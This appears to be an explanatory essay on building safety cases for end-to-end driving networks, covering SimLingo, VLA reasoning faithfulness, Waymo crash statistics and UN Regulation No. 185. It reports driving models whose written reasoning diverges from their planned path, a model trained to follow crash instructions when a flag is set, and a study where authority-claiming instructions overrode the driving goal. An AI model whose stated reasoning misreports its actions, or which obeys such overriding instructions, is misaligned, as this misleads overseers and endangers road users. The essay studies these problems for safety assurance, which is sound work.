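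A module can also do its own job well without keeping the car safe. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, examined simulated crashes by SparseDrive and a second network, DiffusionDrive. Each network had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions. A vehicle counted as detected if the network found it at least half the time at a range of 5 to 35 metres, and the share stayed above 89% under stricter and looser thresholds. DiffusionDrive was best at detecting vehicles that came from the side, but it crashed into them in half of the runs.

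This result counts against treating a good perception score as evidence of safe driving, but it also shows how named modules can help engineers fix a fault. Seyam and colleagues traced the fault to planning, so they retrained only the planning layers, mixing in 50 scenes designed to exploit each planner's weaknesses. Collisions fell from 28.0% to 12.2% of runs for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. However, their diagnosis is coarser than Kou and colleagues would need. It counts everything after detection as planning, so it doesn't distinguish a wrong prediction of where the other car was heading from a bad response to a correct prediction.

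A monitor can use any module output that tends to go wrong when the planned path does, even if the output has no influence on the path. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes small monitors that read the intermediate outputs of four planners and predict which planned paths will collide. If an output has no influence on the path, a requirement to improve it would not make the path safer.

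### Written reasoning

Some newer driving networks, called vision-language-action models, write a short explanation before they plan a path, for example that a pedestrian is stepping onto the crossing and the car will slow down. Because an assessor can read this text, it could be a useful module in a safety case if the path depends on it. Several groups have tested whether it does.

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of one model with different information removed and scored each on three seconds of simulated driving. The full version received camera images and a text summary of the car's speed, recent movement and route, and it learned to write out its reasoning before planning.

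| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Full version | 92.38 |
| Without reasoning | 92.60 |
| Without reasoning or images | 92.54 |
| Without the text summary | 79.19 |
| Full version, with a contradictory decision swapped into its reasoning | 92.17 |

The model drove as well without camera images as with them. This result reflects the test as much as the model, because over three seconds most cars keep doing what they were already doing. In a second experiment, whose result is harder to attribute to the test, the same group mirrored the sideways movement in the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for one direction and planned a path in the other.

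Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, left finished models as they were and edited the reasoning in the middle of a run. They rewrote the stated decision, say from "nudge left" to "nudge right", or deleted the text. From each shift in the path they subtracted the shift that a harmless paraphrase caused, and for scale they also blanked the cameras. On recorded driving events, three of their four models gave these results:

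| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Cameras blanked | Path ended on the side the text stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.26 m | 0.67 m | 2.58 m | 66 of 74 |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 m | 0.22 m | 3.24 m | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.64 m | 0.01 m | 3.28 m | 71 of 155 |

AutoVLA's reasoning text describes its path well but has little effect on it. Removing the text changed the path more than reversing its meaning did. The text and path probably match because they share a source. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, which could shape both. An assessor who only compared the text with the path would wrongly conclude that the text was steering the car.

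Alpamayo-1.5 responds most to a change of meaning, but only about a fifth as much as it does to blank cameras. Its stated direction predicts which side its path ends on no better than chance. This measure may be too strict, because a car that nudges left around a parked truck and then returns to its lane can end up on either side. But Manalu and colleagues also found cases where, after they erased an object from the images, the model updated its reasoning while its path stayed almost the same.

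Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) report in *CausalDriveBench* that contradictory reasoning left Alpamayo-1.5's path unchanged. They tested this on one scene, so Manalu and colleagues' average over 349 events deserves more weight. Across 13 models, Chembu and colleagues also found almost no correlation (r = −0.1) between answering cause-and-effect questions correctly and planning an accurate path. This correlation compares models with one another, so it can't show what happens inside any of them.

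Retraining can change these results too. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same architecture as Alpamayo-R1 and differs only in having had an extra round of reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs. Swapping in a decision from another scene moved Alpamayo-R1's path by 0.07 metres and Alpamayo-1.5's by 0.48 metres. A developer who relies on what a module or a written explanation does would have to repeat the experiment for every new version.

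### Networks with no named modules

A single learned model such as Wayve's has no prediction module for which an engineer could write a requirement. UniSTPA's analysis of development stages still applies, since leaving weaving traffic out of the training scenes is a mistake for any network. For the rest of the analysis, the analyst has to go back to drawing the network as one box and write requirements for the path it outputs, such as keeping a safe gap when another vehicle moves across.

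Testers can still find out what the path depends on by changing what the cameras show. *What Do They See?* (2026) erased objects one at a time from the front-camera images of 210 scenes and recorded how Alpamayo 1, a later name for Alpamayo-R1, changed its path. Vehicles and pedestrians in the car's way had the most influence, as they should, and traffic lights had more influence than their small size in the image would suggest. The model also reacted strongly to some objects that a human driver would ignore. Examining a network's internal activity can reveal similar faults. *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) extracted recognisable concepts from this activity in one network and found that learned correlations with no clear causal basis often affected its choice of path.

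Tests like these can disprove a claim more easily than they can support one. A single scene in which the car brakes for an irrelevant object disproves the claim that it never does. Even if the 210 scenes were representative and the network reacted sensibly in all of them, by the 3/p rule this would show only that it reacts badly in fewer than about 1 scene in 70.

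## SimLingo, argued by driving situation

Engineers can also divide a safety case by what the car is doing, such as turning, overtaking or stopping. This suits a network with no named modules, because testers can watch a car cross an intersection without knowing how the network works inside. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, called RAISE. Its example is SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives from camera images and takes instructions in plain English.

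### How SimLingo works

Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025) built SimLingo at Wayve and the University of Tübingen, starting from a small language model that can also process images. SimLingo receives a front camera image, the car's speed, and directions as either GPS points or a command such as "turn left". It writes a short comment on what the car should do and why, then outputs two sets of points. One set marks the path at one-metre intervals, and the other marks where the car should be every quarter of a second. Two simple controllers turn these points into steering and acceleration.

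The training data came from a rule-based program driving in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Adding instructions to those recordings would have taught the model little, because it could predict the right action from the image alone. Renz and colleagues therefore used a method they call Action Dreaming, in which they computed several alternative futures for each scene, such as changing lanes, accelerating or hitting a traffic cone, and wrote an instruction for each.

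Some of these instructions are deliberately dangerous, and each instruction is labeled as safe or unsafe to carry out. The prompt includes a switch called the Dreamer flag. SimLingo should follow every instruction when the flag is on, even one to crash, and reject the dangerous ones when it is off.

### Hazardous events and safe events

RAISE begins with hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), an early step in ISO 26262. Analysts list a system's functions, work out how each could fail, and pair each failure with the situations in which it might happen. They rate each pair, called a hazardous event, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises, and how easily the people involved could still avoid the harm. They then set a safety goal for each of the most serious events.

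Yu and colleagues give SimLingo five functions:

1. Process information from the camera properly.
2. Reach the specified destination.
3. Comment on the current driving situation.
4. Align its actions with language (they write only "align the action space").
5. Reject dangerous instructions.

They also list nine situations: the car is at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, increasing speed, keeping a constant speed, slowing down, stopping, or reversing.

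HARA under ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, but a model that obeys an instruction to run a red light may be working as its developers trained it to. Yu and colleagues treat rejecting dangerous instructions as a function, so obeying such an instruction counts as a malfunction and HARA applies as usual.

They introduce the safe event, which records what should happen when a user gives a suitable instruction in one of the nine situations. Safe events have no risk rating.

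### "Go faster now" at a red light

Suppose SimLingo is approaching a red light, with traffic crossing ahead, and the user tells it to go faster. The malfunction is obeying, and the hazardous event is driving into the crossing traffic. An analyst would probably rate this severe, common enough to matter, and hard for the other drivers to avoid. In the matching safe event, the light is green, the road is clear, and SimLingo speeds up.

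The branch of the safety case might then look like this. The first three rows follow Yu and colleagues, and the rest apply their approach to the example.

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use |
| Function | SimLingo rejects dangerous user instructions |
| Situation | It does so at an intersection |
| Hazard | It rejects an instruction to speed up towards a red light |
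| Lowest-level claims | The car stops before the line, however the user words the instruction, in every kind of weather and traffic it is meant to handle |
| Evidence | Simulated drives with many wordings, and a count of how often the car crossed the line |

The lowest-level claims have to be about the car's movement, because SimLingo could write that it is refusing an instruction and still accelerate. Some of the models that Manalu and colleagues tested similarly changed their explanation while barely changing their path. Rejecting the instruction is also not enough if the car would have run the red light anyway, so this branch depends on SimLingo's ordinary driving.

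### Why the two patterns need each other

RAISE has two argument patterns, both written in GSN. The claim in the Reject Instruction pattern is that the model rejects dangerous instructions in each situation, and the claim in the Accept Adequate Instructions pattern is that it carries out suitable ones. Rejecting every instruction would satisfy the first claim and following every instruction would satisfy the second, so SimLingo has to distinguish safe instructions from dangerous ones only if both claims must hold.

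Yu and colleagues justify the second pattern mainly by the need to reach the destination without too many simulator penalty points. A better safety reason is that a passenger who shouts "stop" may have seen a child whom the camera missed.

Testers should report the two error rates separately, as they would for a filter on harmful requests to a language model. If 1 instruction in 1,000 is dangerous, a model that obeys everything responds correctly 99.9% of the time.

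### What the published tests measured

Renz and colleagues tested instruction following in a simulated town that they had kept out of the training data. SimLingo planned a response to each instruction but did not drive it, and a simple rule decided whether the plan was a success:

| Instruction | Rule for success |
|---|---|
| Speed up or slow down | A line fitted to the planned speeds slopes the right way by more than 5% of the current speed |
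| Reach a target speed | The final planned speed is within 20% of the target, or of the speed reached in the computed future |
| Change lane | The path ends closer to the requested position than to where the rule-based driver went |
| Drive at an object | The path is closer to the collision course than to the rule-based driver's path (if the two are nearly the same, the plan must match the collision course and its speed) |

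SimLingo succeeded 72.96% of the time. A version trained only on CARLA's standard commands succeeded about a quarter of the time (24.52% in the paper's table, 28.22% in its text).

This result cannot support the claim that SimLingo rejects dangerous instructions, because the Dreamer flag was on. The supplementary material for *SimLingo* (2025) includes the instruction "Ram into the construction cone", and a plan to hit the cone counted as a success. If anything, the score is a defeater, since it shows that the model can carry out the actions it is supposed to refuse. Yu and colleagues assume that SimLingo is in "action mode", so a full safety case would also need to show that nobody can turn the flag on in a moving car.

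Renz and colleagues trained SimLingo to refuse by turning the flag off for half of the Action Dreaming examples, but they report no refusal rate. The red-light branch therefore has no published evidence at its lowest level. *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, would not fill this gap, because it includes only six cases in which the model should refuse or choose a safer alternative. Even if the six were a fair sample and a model passed them all, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails less than about 39% of the time.

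There is more evidence that SimLingo accepts suitable instructions, though the rules for passing are lenient. If the rule-based driver stays in its lane, a path that covers just over half the distance to the next lane counts as a lane change, so a car left straddling the line could pass. The lane-change examples also leave out intersections. SimLingo did drive the 220 short routes of Bench2Drive in CARLA. Its driving score was 86.08 with commands such as "turn left" and 85.07 with GPS points, so it can apparently follow basic directions.

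You et al. used a harder test. They ran each scene twice, with two instructions that were both safe but could not both be followed, such as turning left and going straight on. A model that always turns left would pass half of these runs but never both runs in a pair. Across the main models they tested in CARLA, including SimLingo, 93.2% of successful runs had no successful counterpart under the other instruction. A model that follows one instruction correctly may therefore only be doing what it would have done anyway. The figure pools several models, so SimLingo's own result may be better or worse.

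SimLingo's ordinary driving is also too weak for the top claim. It completed 67% of the Bench2Drive routes without an infraction. It succeeded in 88% of emergency-braking tests, but only 57% of overtaking tests and 53% of tests that required giving way. Its driving score is higher, at 85 out of 100, because that score gives partial credit, so a car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes its route still scores 50.

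### Gaps between the nine situations

Situations can overlap. A car might be overtaking and speeding up as it nears an intersection, and tests of each situation alone would not show that it can handle all three together. Nine situations make 36 possible pairs, although some, such as reversing while overtaking, can be ruled out.

Most of the nine situations describe the car's own manoeuvre, but the danger often comes from someone else. CARLA's scenarios include a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, a driver running a red light and an ambulance approaching from behind. An analyst could place each of these under several of the situations or overlook it.

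Cases where the car should act but doesn't are especially hard to classify. *RoG-DAgger* (2026) reports that when another vehicle blocks the whole road, SimLingo often keeps its speed and hits the vehicle. This is a failure to stop, but it happens while the car is holding a constant speed, so an engineer who looked only at recordings of the car stopping would miss it.

That example also shows that success in one situation can reveal little about performance in another. SimLingo was trained on obstacles it could drive around, but not on a fully blocked road. The blocked road comes from *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark that pairs familiar routes with altered versions that have the same location and traffic. All seven recent models tested on it showed significant and consistent failures.

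A result from one driving test can carry over to another if the first test is at least as hard in every way that matters. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest* (2025) ranks test cases on roughly this basis, so that success in a more critical case implies that success is possible in a less critical one. Overtaking and making a U-turn can't obviously be ranked this way. SimLingo can overtake at least some of the time, but it failed to follow the instruction "Do a U-Turn", which it had never seen in training.

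The wording of an instruction can also affect how well the model drives. *ICR-Drive* (2026) tested two types of language-driven model on the same CARLA routes with different instructions. Even paraphrases could make the driving worse, and instructions that were misleading or claimed authority could override the original goal. A thorough safety case would therefore need tests of each situation with many wordings.

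All of SimLingo's evidence comes from simulation. Yu and colleagues include the CARLA simulator in the context of their top claim, so the case does not extend to real roads. But some of the evidence doesn't fit even that narrower claim. The context describes a car whose actions affect what it sees next, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. In the Action Dreaming test, the car never moved and the other road users followed recorded paths. Renz and colleagues write that there is "no evidence that open-loop results transfer to closed-loop", meaning from planning alone to driving.

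### Showing that the list is complete

A conventional car's design supplies a complete list of its components, and everything the car does involves some part on that list, though interactions between parts can still cause trouble. A list of situations comes instead from the analysts' judgement, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this may bias which hazards they select. Even if the car is safe in all nine situations, it is safe overall only if driving includes no others.

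The same point can be written as a sum. If s₁ to s₉ are the listed situations and u is everything else, then

P(harm) ≤ Σ P(sᵢ) × P(harm | sᵢ) + P(u) × P(harm | u)

The sign is ≤ because overlapping situations are counted more than once, which makes the estimate more cautious. Tests in the nine situations can reduce the first term but provide no direct evidence about the second. Suppose the car is allowed one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and spends 1 hour in 10,000 in unlisted situations. Even if it never fails in the listed situations, it must fail no more than once per 10,000 hours spent in the unlisted ones, which nobody has tested.

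Analysts could make the list complete by defining its categories broadly. A moving car is always speeding up, slowing down or keeping a constant speed, so the nine situations already cover nearly all driving in this trivial sense. But "keeping a constant speed" includes both an empty motorway and a street outside a school, so the result for that category would depend on which scenes the testers chose. Narrower categories are easier to test, but there would soon be too many of them.

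The further argument therefore has to show that the list is complete and that the tests in each category are representative, the same two properties OASISS checks in a dataset. The University of York's *SACE* (2022), a method for assuring whole autonomous systems, treats defining and validating the operating scenarios as a separate activity with its own argument pattern. Yu and colleagues don't describe such a step, but one could be added to RAISE.

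Recorded driving could supply some of the evidence. If engineers sorted 30,000 representative hours of it into their categories and every situation fit, the 3/p rule would support a claim that unlisted situations arise less than once in 10,000 hours. This test would work only if the categories were narrow enough that a situation could fall outside them.

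## Waymo's fleet, argued from crash rates

A safety argument can also rest on crash rates alone, without examining how the software works. If a fleet drives enough miles, anyone can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers on the same streets. This avoids the problem with RAISE's list of situations, because a fleet in ordinary service meets the unlisted situations about as often as they really occur.

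Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detailed record of this kind, but its software is probably not a single learned model. In *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, the journalist Junko Yoshida asked whether Waymo had begun using EMMA, an end-to-end model from its research team. A spokesperson answered that "pure E2E models aren't enough" to guarantee safety at scale, and that Waymo combines end-to-end learning with other methods. Waymo's fleet is therefore a test of arguing safety from crash rates, but it can't show that a single learned model would pass.

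### What Waymo decides before a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes how Waymo builds its safety case. The top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk", which Waymo divides by type of hazard. Architectural hazards come from the design of the vehicle, such as a blind spot between two sensors. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running a taxi service, such as a stranger getting into the car. The behavioural part of the case would look much the same for an end-to-end car, since it concerns only what the car does on the road.

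Each branch has acceptance criteria based on measurable indicators. Lagging indicators count harm that has happened, such as collisions. Leading indicators track warning signs, such as hazardous driving that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Some criteria apply to single events and others only to totals. Waymo wants both, since a fleet with a good average may still do something inexcusable at one crossing.

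Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it releases new software. They include cybersecurity, compliance with traffic rules and stops that block other traffic. Two bear directly on crash rates:

- *Predicted collision risk.* Waymo combines real collisions and near-collisions with simulations of how such events could have turned out. From these it predicts a collision rate per million miles at each level of severity, and compares that with a human benchmark.
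- *Collision avoidance testing.* Another road user starts a conflict, and Waymo compares its software's response with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the danger. This is a harder standard than the average driver, who is sometimes drunk or on the phone.

A safety board makes the final decision on whether and how to release the software. It can introduce the software gradually, cap the fleet's mileage and allocate more miles to some cities than others. A cap limits the harm from a wrong prediction. If a release caused one serious crash per million miles, a cap of 100,000 miles would keep the expected number of serious crashes to 0.1.

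An outsider can't reproduce this decision because the paper gives no numerical targets. Favarò and her co-workers also say that nobody can yet combine all the different risks into one figure. The crash record is much easier to check. Waymo uses it to test its predictions after deployment, and says that it judges whether the system is "safe enough" in the safety case, before release.

### The record to June 2026

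By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The counts below follow from the reductions that Waymo publishes:

| Crashes involving | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
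| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

The comparison includes crashes that were someone else's fault. Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also adjusts the human injury-crash rate for unreported crashes, which federal researchers estimate are about 32% of all injury crashes. Dividing by 0.68 raises that rate by 47%, but without the adjustment Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%.

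A less obvious mistake is to compare different units. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the human benchmark has to count vehicles too. Across the United States in 2022, police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a taxi fleet with the first number would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it is.

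Three serious crashes may seem too few to support a percentage. Waymo computes its intervals from the Poisson distribution, which gives the probability of k crashes when the expected number is μ:

P(k) = e^(−μ) μᵏ / k!

For three observed crashes, the 95% confidence interval for μ is about 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 expected crashes is treated as exact, this interval corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. For injury crashes, where the count is much larger, the same method gives 79% to 85%.

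The intervals widen quickly once the data are split up. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. A fleet with the same crash rate as human drivers would have no serious crashes there about 15% of the time.

The reduction in crashes also varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169, and these make up nearly half of the fleet's injury crashes. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covered 56.7 million miles and estimated a 96% reduction in injury crashes at intersections, with a confidence interval of 87% to 99%.

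### Outside checks

Waymo collected the mileage data, chose the benchmark and did the calculations itself, so an independent result is valuable. In July 2026, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that the fleet had 68% fewer crashes per mile and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers between 2021 and 2024.

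Driverless car companies had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, so IIHS researchers read the crash reports by hand and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. An airbag deployment counted, for example, while a complaint of pain from someone who then left the scene did not. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million miles for Waymo's driverless cars. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 203 crashes, so the difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded nearly 140.

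The results vary by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own study reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. The two studies cover different years and crash severities, so they don't contradict each other, but they give rather different impressions of how well the cars drive in that city.

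The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two further limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, and freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Waymo replies to the second point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That seems right to me, but it doesn't address the lack of freeway driving. Quartz (2026) reports a related criticism from analysts, that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance.

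Other companies have to report their crashes but not their miles, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works around this by comparing the mix of crash types, which needs no mileage and covers every company that files reports. A mix can show that a fleet has relatively few crashes at intersections, but not whether it has few crashes. IIHS wants a national system for reporting both crashes and mileage. (UN Regulation No. 185 has reporting duties of its own for cars in service.)

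### How many miles a claim needs

Suppose a regulator requires a mean of at least 3.85 million km between collisions. By the 3/p rule, the developer needs

3.0 × 3.85 million ≈ 11.5 million km

without a collision to support that at 95% confidence. If the testers decide in advance to tolerate one collision, the multiplier rises from 3.0 to 4.74 and the distance to about 18.3 million km. Waymo's fleet covers either distance within a few weeks. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes a total of more than 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet drove about 50 million miles in the following three months, or 4 million a week.

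Deaths are much rarer. The US rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). To support a claim of fewer than 1.1, a fleet would need to drive about 272 million miles without a death, almost exactly the distance Waymo has driven. One death would raise the requirement to about 430 million miles. Either result would show only that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To support a claim that they cause 80% fewer deaths, the fleet would need to drive nearly 1.4 billion miles without a death, five times the 272 million.

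Even these sums are generous, because the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and Waymo advises against using a national average at all. Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths on its results page, and says its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result on deaths in the places where it drives.

Engineers have already worked out the limits of this kind of testing for aircraft. The usual target for software whose failure could bring down an airliner is less than one failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can demonstrate such a figure by testing. The 3/p rule would require three billion hours without a failure, or 1,000 copies running day and night for about 340 years. Backup versions of the software do not solve the problem, because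 testing alone cannot show that they fail independently, just as it cannot for a car's two sensor channels.

Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by asking what a clean record predicts. Suppose a tester begins with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally likely. After T hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another t hours is

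T / (T + t)

When t equals T, this is one half. If the tester has no evidence besides the record, a system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running another year without a failure.

A large fleet can demonstrate a lower failure rate than an aircraft laboratory can, but still not a low enough one. At an average of 20 mph, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would take about 13.6 million hours. Even with no dangerous failures, that would support a claimed rate of about one per 4.5 million hours. The limit for the lane-centring car in Shahbeigi and her co-workers' study was one per 100 million hours.

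### Prior evidence, near misses and simulation

The even chance in Littlewood and Strigini's result assumes that the tester starts with no idea of the failure rate. A tester with good reasons to expect a low rate can claim more from the same record. If those reasons are worth as much as B clean hours, the formula becomes (T + B) / (T + B + t). B is hard to justify. The evidence for it might come from analysing the braking system if the car has separate parts, but for a single learned model it would have to come mostly from tests of behaviour and the record of earlier versions.

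A developer also needs a safety argument for the first mile, before the fleet has a driving record. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, base theirs on validation, rigorous engineering, feedback from the road and the company's safety culture. They accept that the evidence can't yet prove that the fleet meets its risk target, and ask the developer to have good reason to expect low risk and to keep testing that expectation after launch. Each claim in their safety case has an indicator, and after a bad reading the developer may have to ground the fleet until engineers find the cause.

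Near misses are much more common than crashes, so developers can use them to estimate a crash rate from fewer miles. If one near miss in 100 ends in a crash, a fleet with 20 near misses in a million miles has an estimated crash rate of 0.2 per million. At that rate, it would take 100 million miles to observe 20 crashes. But the ratio of near misses to crashes can differ between drivers, and a retrained network is in effect a new driver. It might brake earlier for cars but fail to notice some pedestrians. If engineers identify near misses by hard braking, they would then record fewer of them even though the car had become more dangerous. Wagner and Carlan want developers to keep comparing predictions from early indicators with actual outcomes, which should eventually expose a wrong ratio, though perhaps only after some crashes.

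Simulation can produce the rare events on demand. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers in each with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about deaths, which the fleet can't yet provide. However, it covers only crashes that human drivers have had, and the software may crash in other ways.

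A simulator can also estimate an overall crash rate if its traffic is realistic enough. *TeraSim* (2025) describes about 6,000 simulated drives with the planner from Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. The planner crashed 4.16 times per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the rate for an average human driver. The simulator gave the planner the exact position of every other vehicle, so the test excluded perception errors. An end-to-end network has no separate planner to receive those positions, so the simulator would also have to generate realistic camera images, and any flaw in them would affect the result.

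### When the test data are in doubt

These calculations all assume that the data can be trusted. Suppose a perception component must find at least 98% of the objects it should, a measure called recall. If its recall is 99.5% on a large test set, it appears to pass comfortably.

But if 2% of the objects on real roads are of a kind that the test set lacks, the score covers only the other 98%. The component's recall on the missing kind could be anything from 0 to 100%. Overall recall is then

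0.98 × 0.995 + 0.02 × x

where x is the unknown recall. If the component finds half of the missing kind, the total is 98.5%, which is still above the target. But the full range runs from 97.5% to 99.5%, so its lower end is below 98% and the test no longer supports the claim. More test images of the familiar kind would not narrow the range at all.

Waymo notes that the cities in its data have no appreciable snowfall, so the record can't support a claim about safety in a snowy city such as Minneapolis. The count of serious crashes is also uncertain. Waymo marks a crash as "unknown" rather than serious until it has the police report, so the count could rise from three to five, which would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

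Such doubts matter less when the result exceeds the claim by a wide margin. The claim that Waymo's fleet is safer than the average human driver survives nearly all of them, because Waymo could have overlooked 40 serious crashes and still had a lower crash rate. But a single misclassified crash could defeat a claim of one failure in 100 million hours.

### What retraining does to old miles

The 271.3 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software and several generations of hardware. Waymo pools them because splitting them up would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it notes that researchers do the same when they study automatic braking across several manufacturers. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how much harm the service has prevented so far, but it doesn't show how safe the current version is, which matters more to a passenger today.

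Pooling crashes across software releases can hide a bad one. If the software that drove the latest 20 million miles had been only as safe as a human driver, it would have added about four serious crashes. The overall reduction would still have been about 88%, down from 95%.

Under a strict reading of the 3/p rule, the mileage count restarts with each software release. The human rate for serious crashes in Waymo's areas is 0.21 per million miles, so a new version needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. The fleet would cover that distance in under four weeks if every car switched to the new version at once. The same test for deaths would take about 16 months, and Waymo would surely have changed the software again by then.

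Showing that a new version is no worse than the old one is harder still. Waymo's rate so far is 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, so the 3/p rule would require the new version to drive another 271 million miles without one. A version exactly as safe as the old one would have only a 5% chance of passing that test.

Waymo's practice lies between pooling data from all software versions and starting again with each new one. Favarò and her co-workers say that its reviews combine tests of the new version with data from earlier ones that "remain behaviorally relevant". An assessor could express this by giving old miles less weight. If each counts as a tenth of a new mile, 271.3 million miles and 3 crashes become 27 million miles and 0.3 crashes. But the assessor can't determine from the crash record alone whether the right weight is a tenth or zero, and a single network has no separate parts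 that engineers could use to argue that a change was harmless.

Miles driven on earlier software are also evidence about the company. Waymo's first comparison, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. After 38 times the distance and many software updates, the reduction is 82%. Waymo has evidently been good at not releasing dangerous software. Chen and colleagues' process evidence for Wayve lacked this link between how a company works and how its cars drive.

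The link is weaker than it looks from the mileage, because the evidence is now counted in releases rather than miles. If a company had issued 30 versions and none had been dangerous, the 3/p rule would support only the claim that fewer than 1 in 10 of its versions are dangerous. The rule also assumes that the next version comes from much the same process as the last. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Yoshida that a Waymo car with end-to-end software would be "a completely different vehicle", and that anyone who said the old safety data carried over would be making "a really suspect claim".

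## UN Regulation No. 185 and its safety case

Waymo's own safety board decides whether new software is good enough to release. Under UN Regulation No. 185, a manufacturer would also have to convince a government authority. The regulation covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions (Level 3 and above). It requires a safety case but gives little guidance on how the manufacturer should divide the argument or how much evidence is enough.

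### Two rules with the same technical content

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted No. 185 on 24 June 2026, together with Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26, which has the same technical requirements. There are two regulations because countries check cars in different ways. In Europe and Japan, an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, and other countries recognise the approval. No. 185 suits this system. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator investigates afterwards. Countries that vote for a GTR start a process to put all or part of it into national law, but can still decline to adopt it if they explain why, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

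Twelve parties voted for the GTR, including China, the EU, Japan, the UK and the United States. Three countries abstained, according to the session report in *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. China had told an earlier meeting that its national rule follows the draft GTR but adds more detailed provisions.

No. 185 is not yet in force. The formal notice that the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July gives countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave a shorter estimate, that it would take effect within about a month.

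### What the manufacturer has to show

The safety case must contain claims, arguments and evidence, and the authority reviews it. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

The draft that NHTSA published in January 2026 lists what this requires on the road. The car must obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects and events, react properly to emergency vehicles, avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably and avoid collisions. It must do this in ordinary traffic, in critical situations and when something in the car fails. If it cannot continue, it must bring itself to a safer state, such as a stop at the roadside. These requirements describe what the car does, so they apply equally whether it has one network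 or fifty modules.

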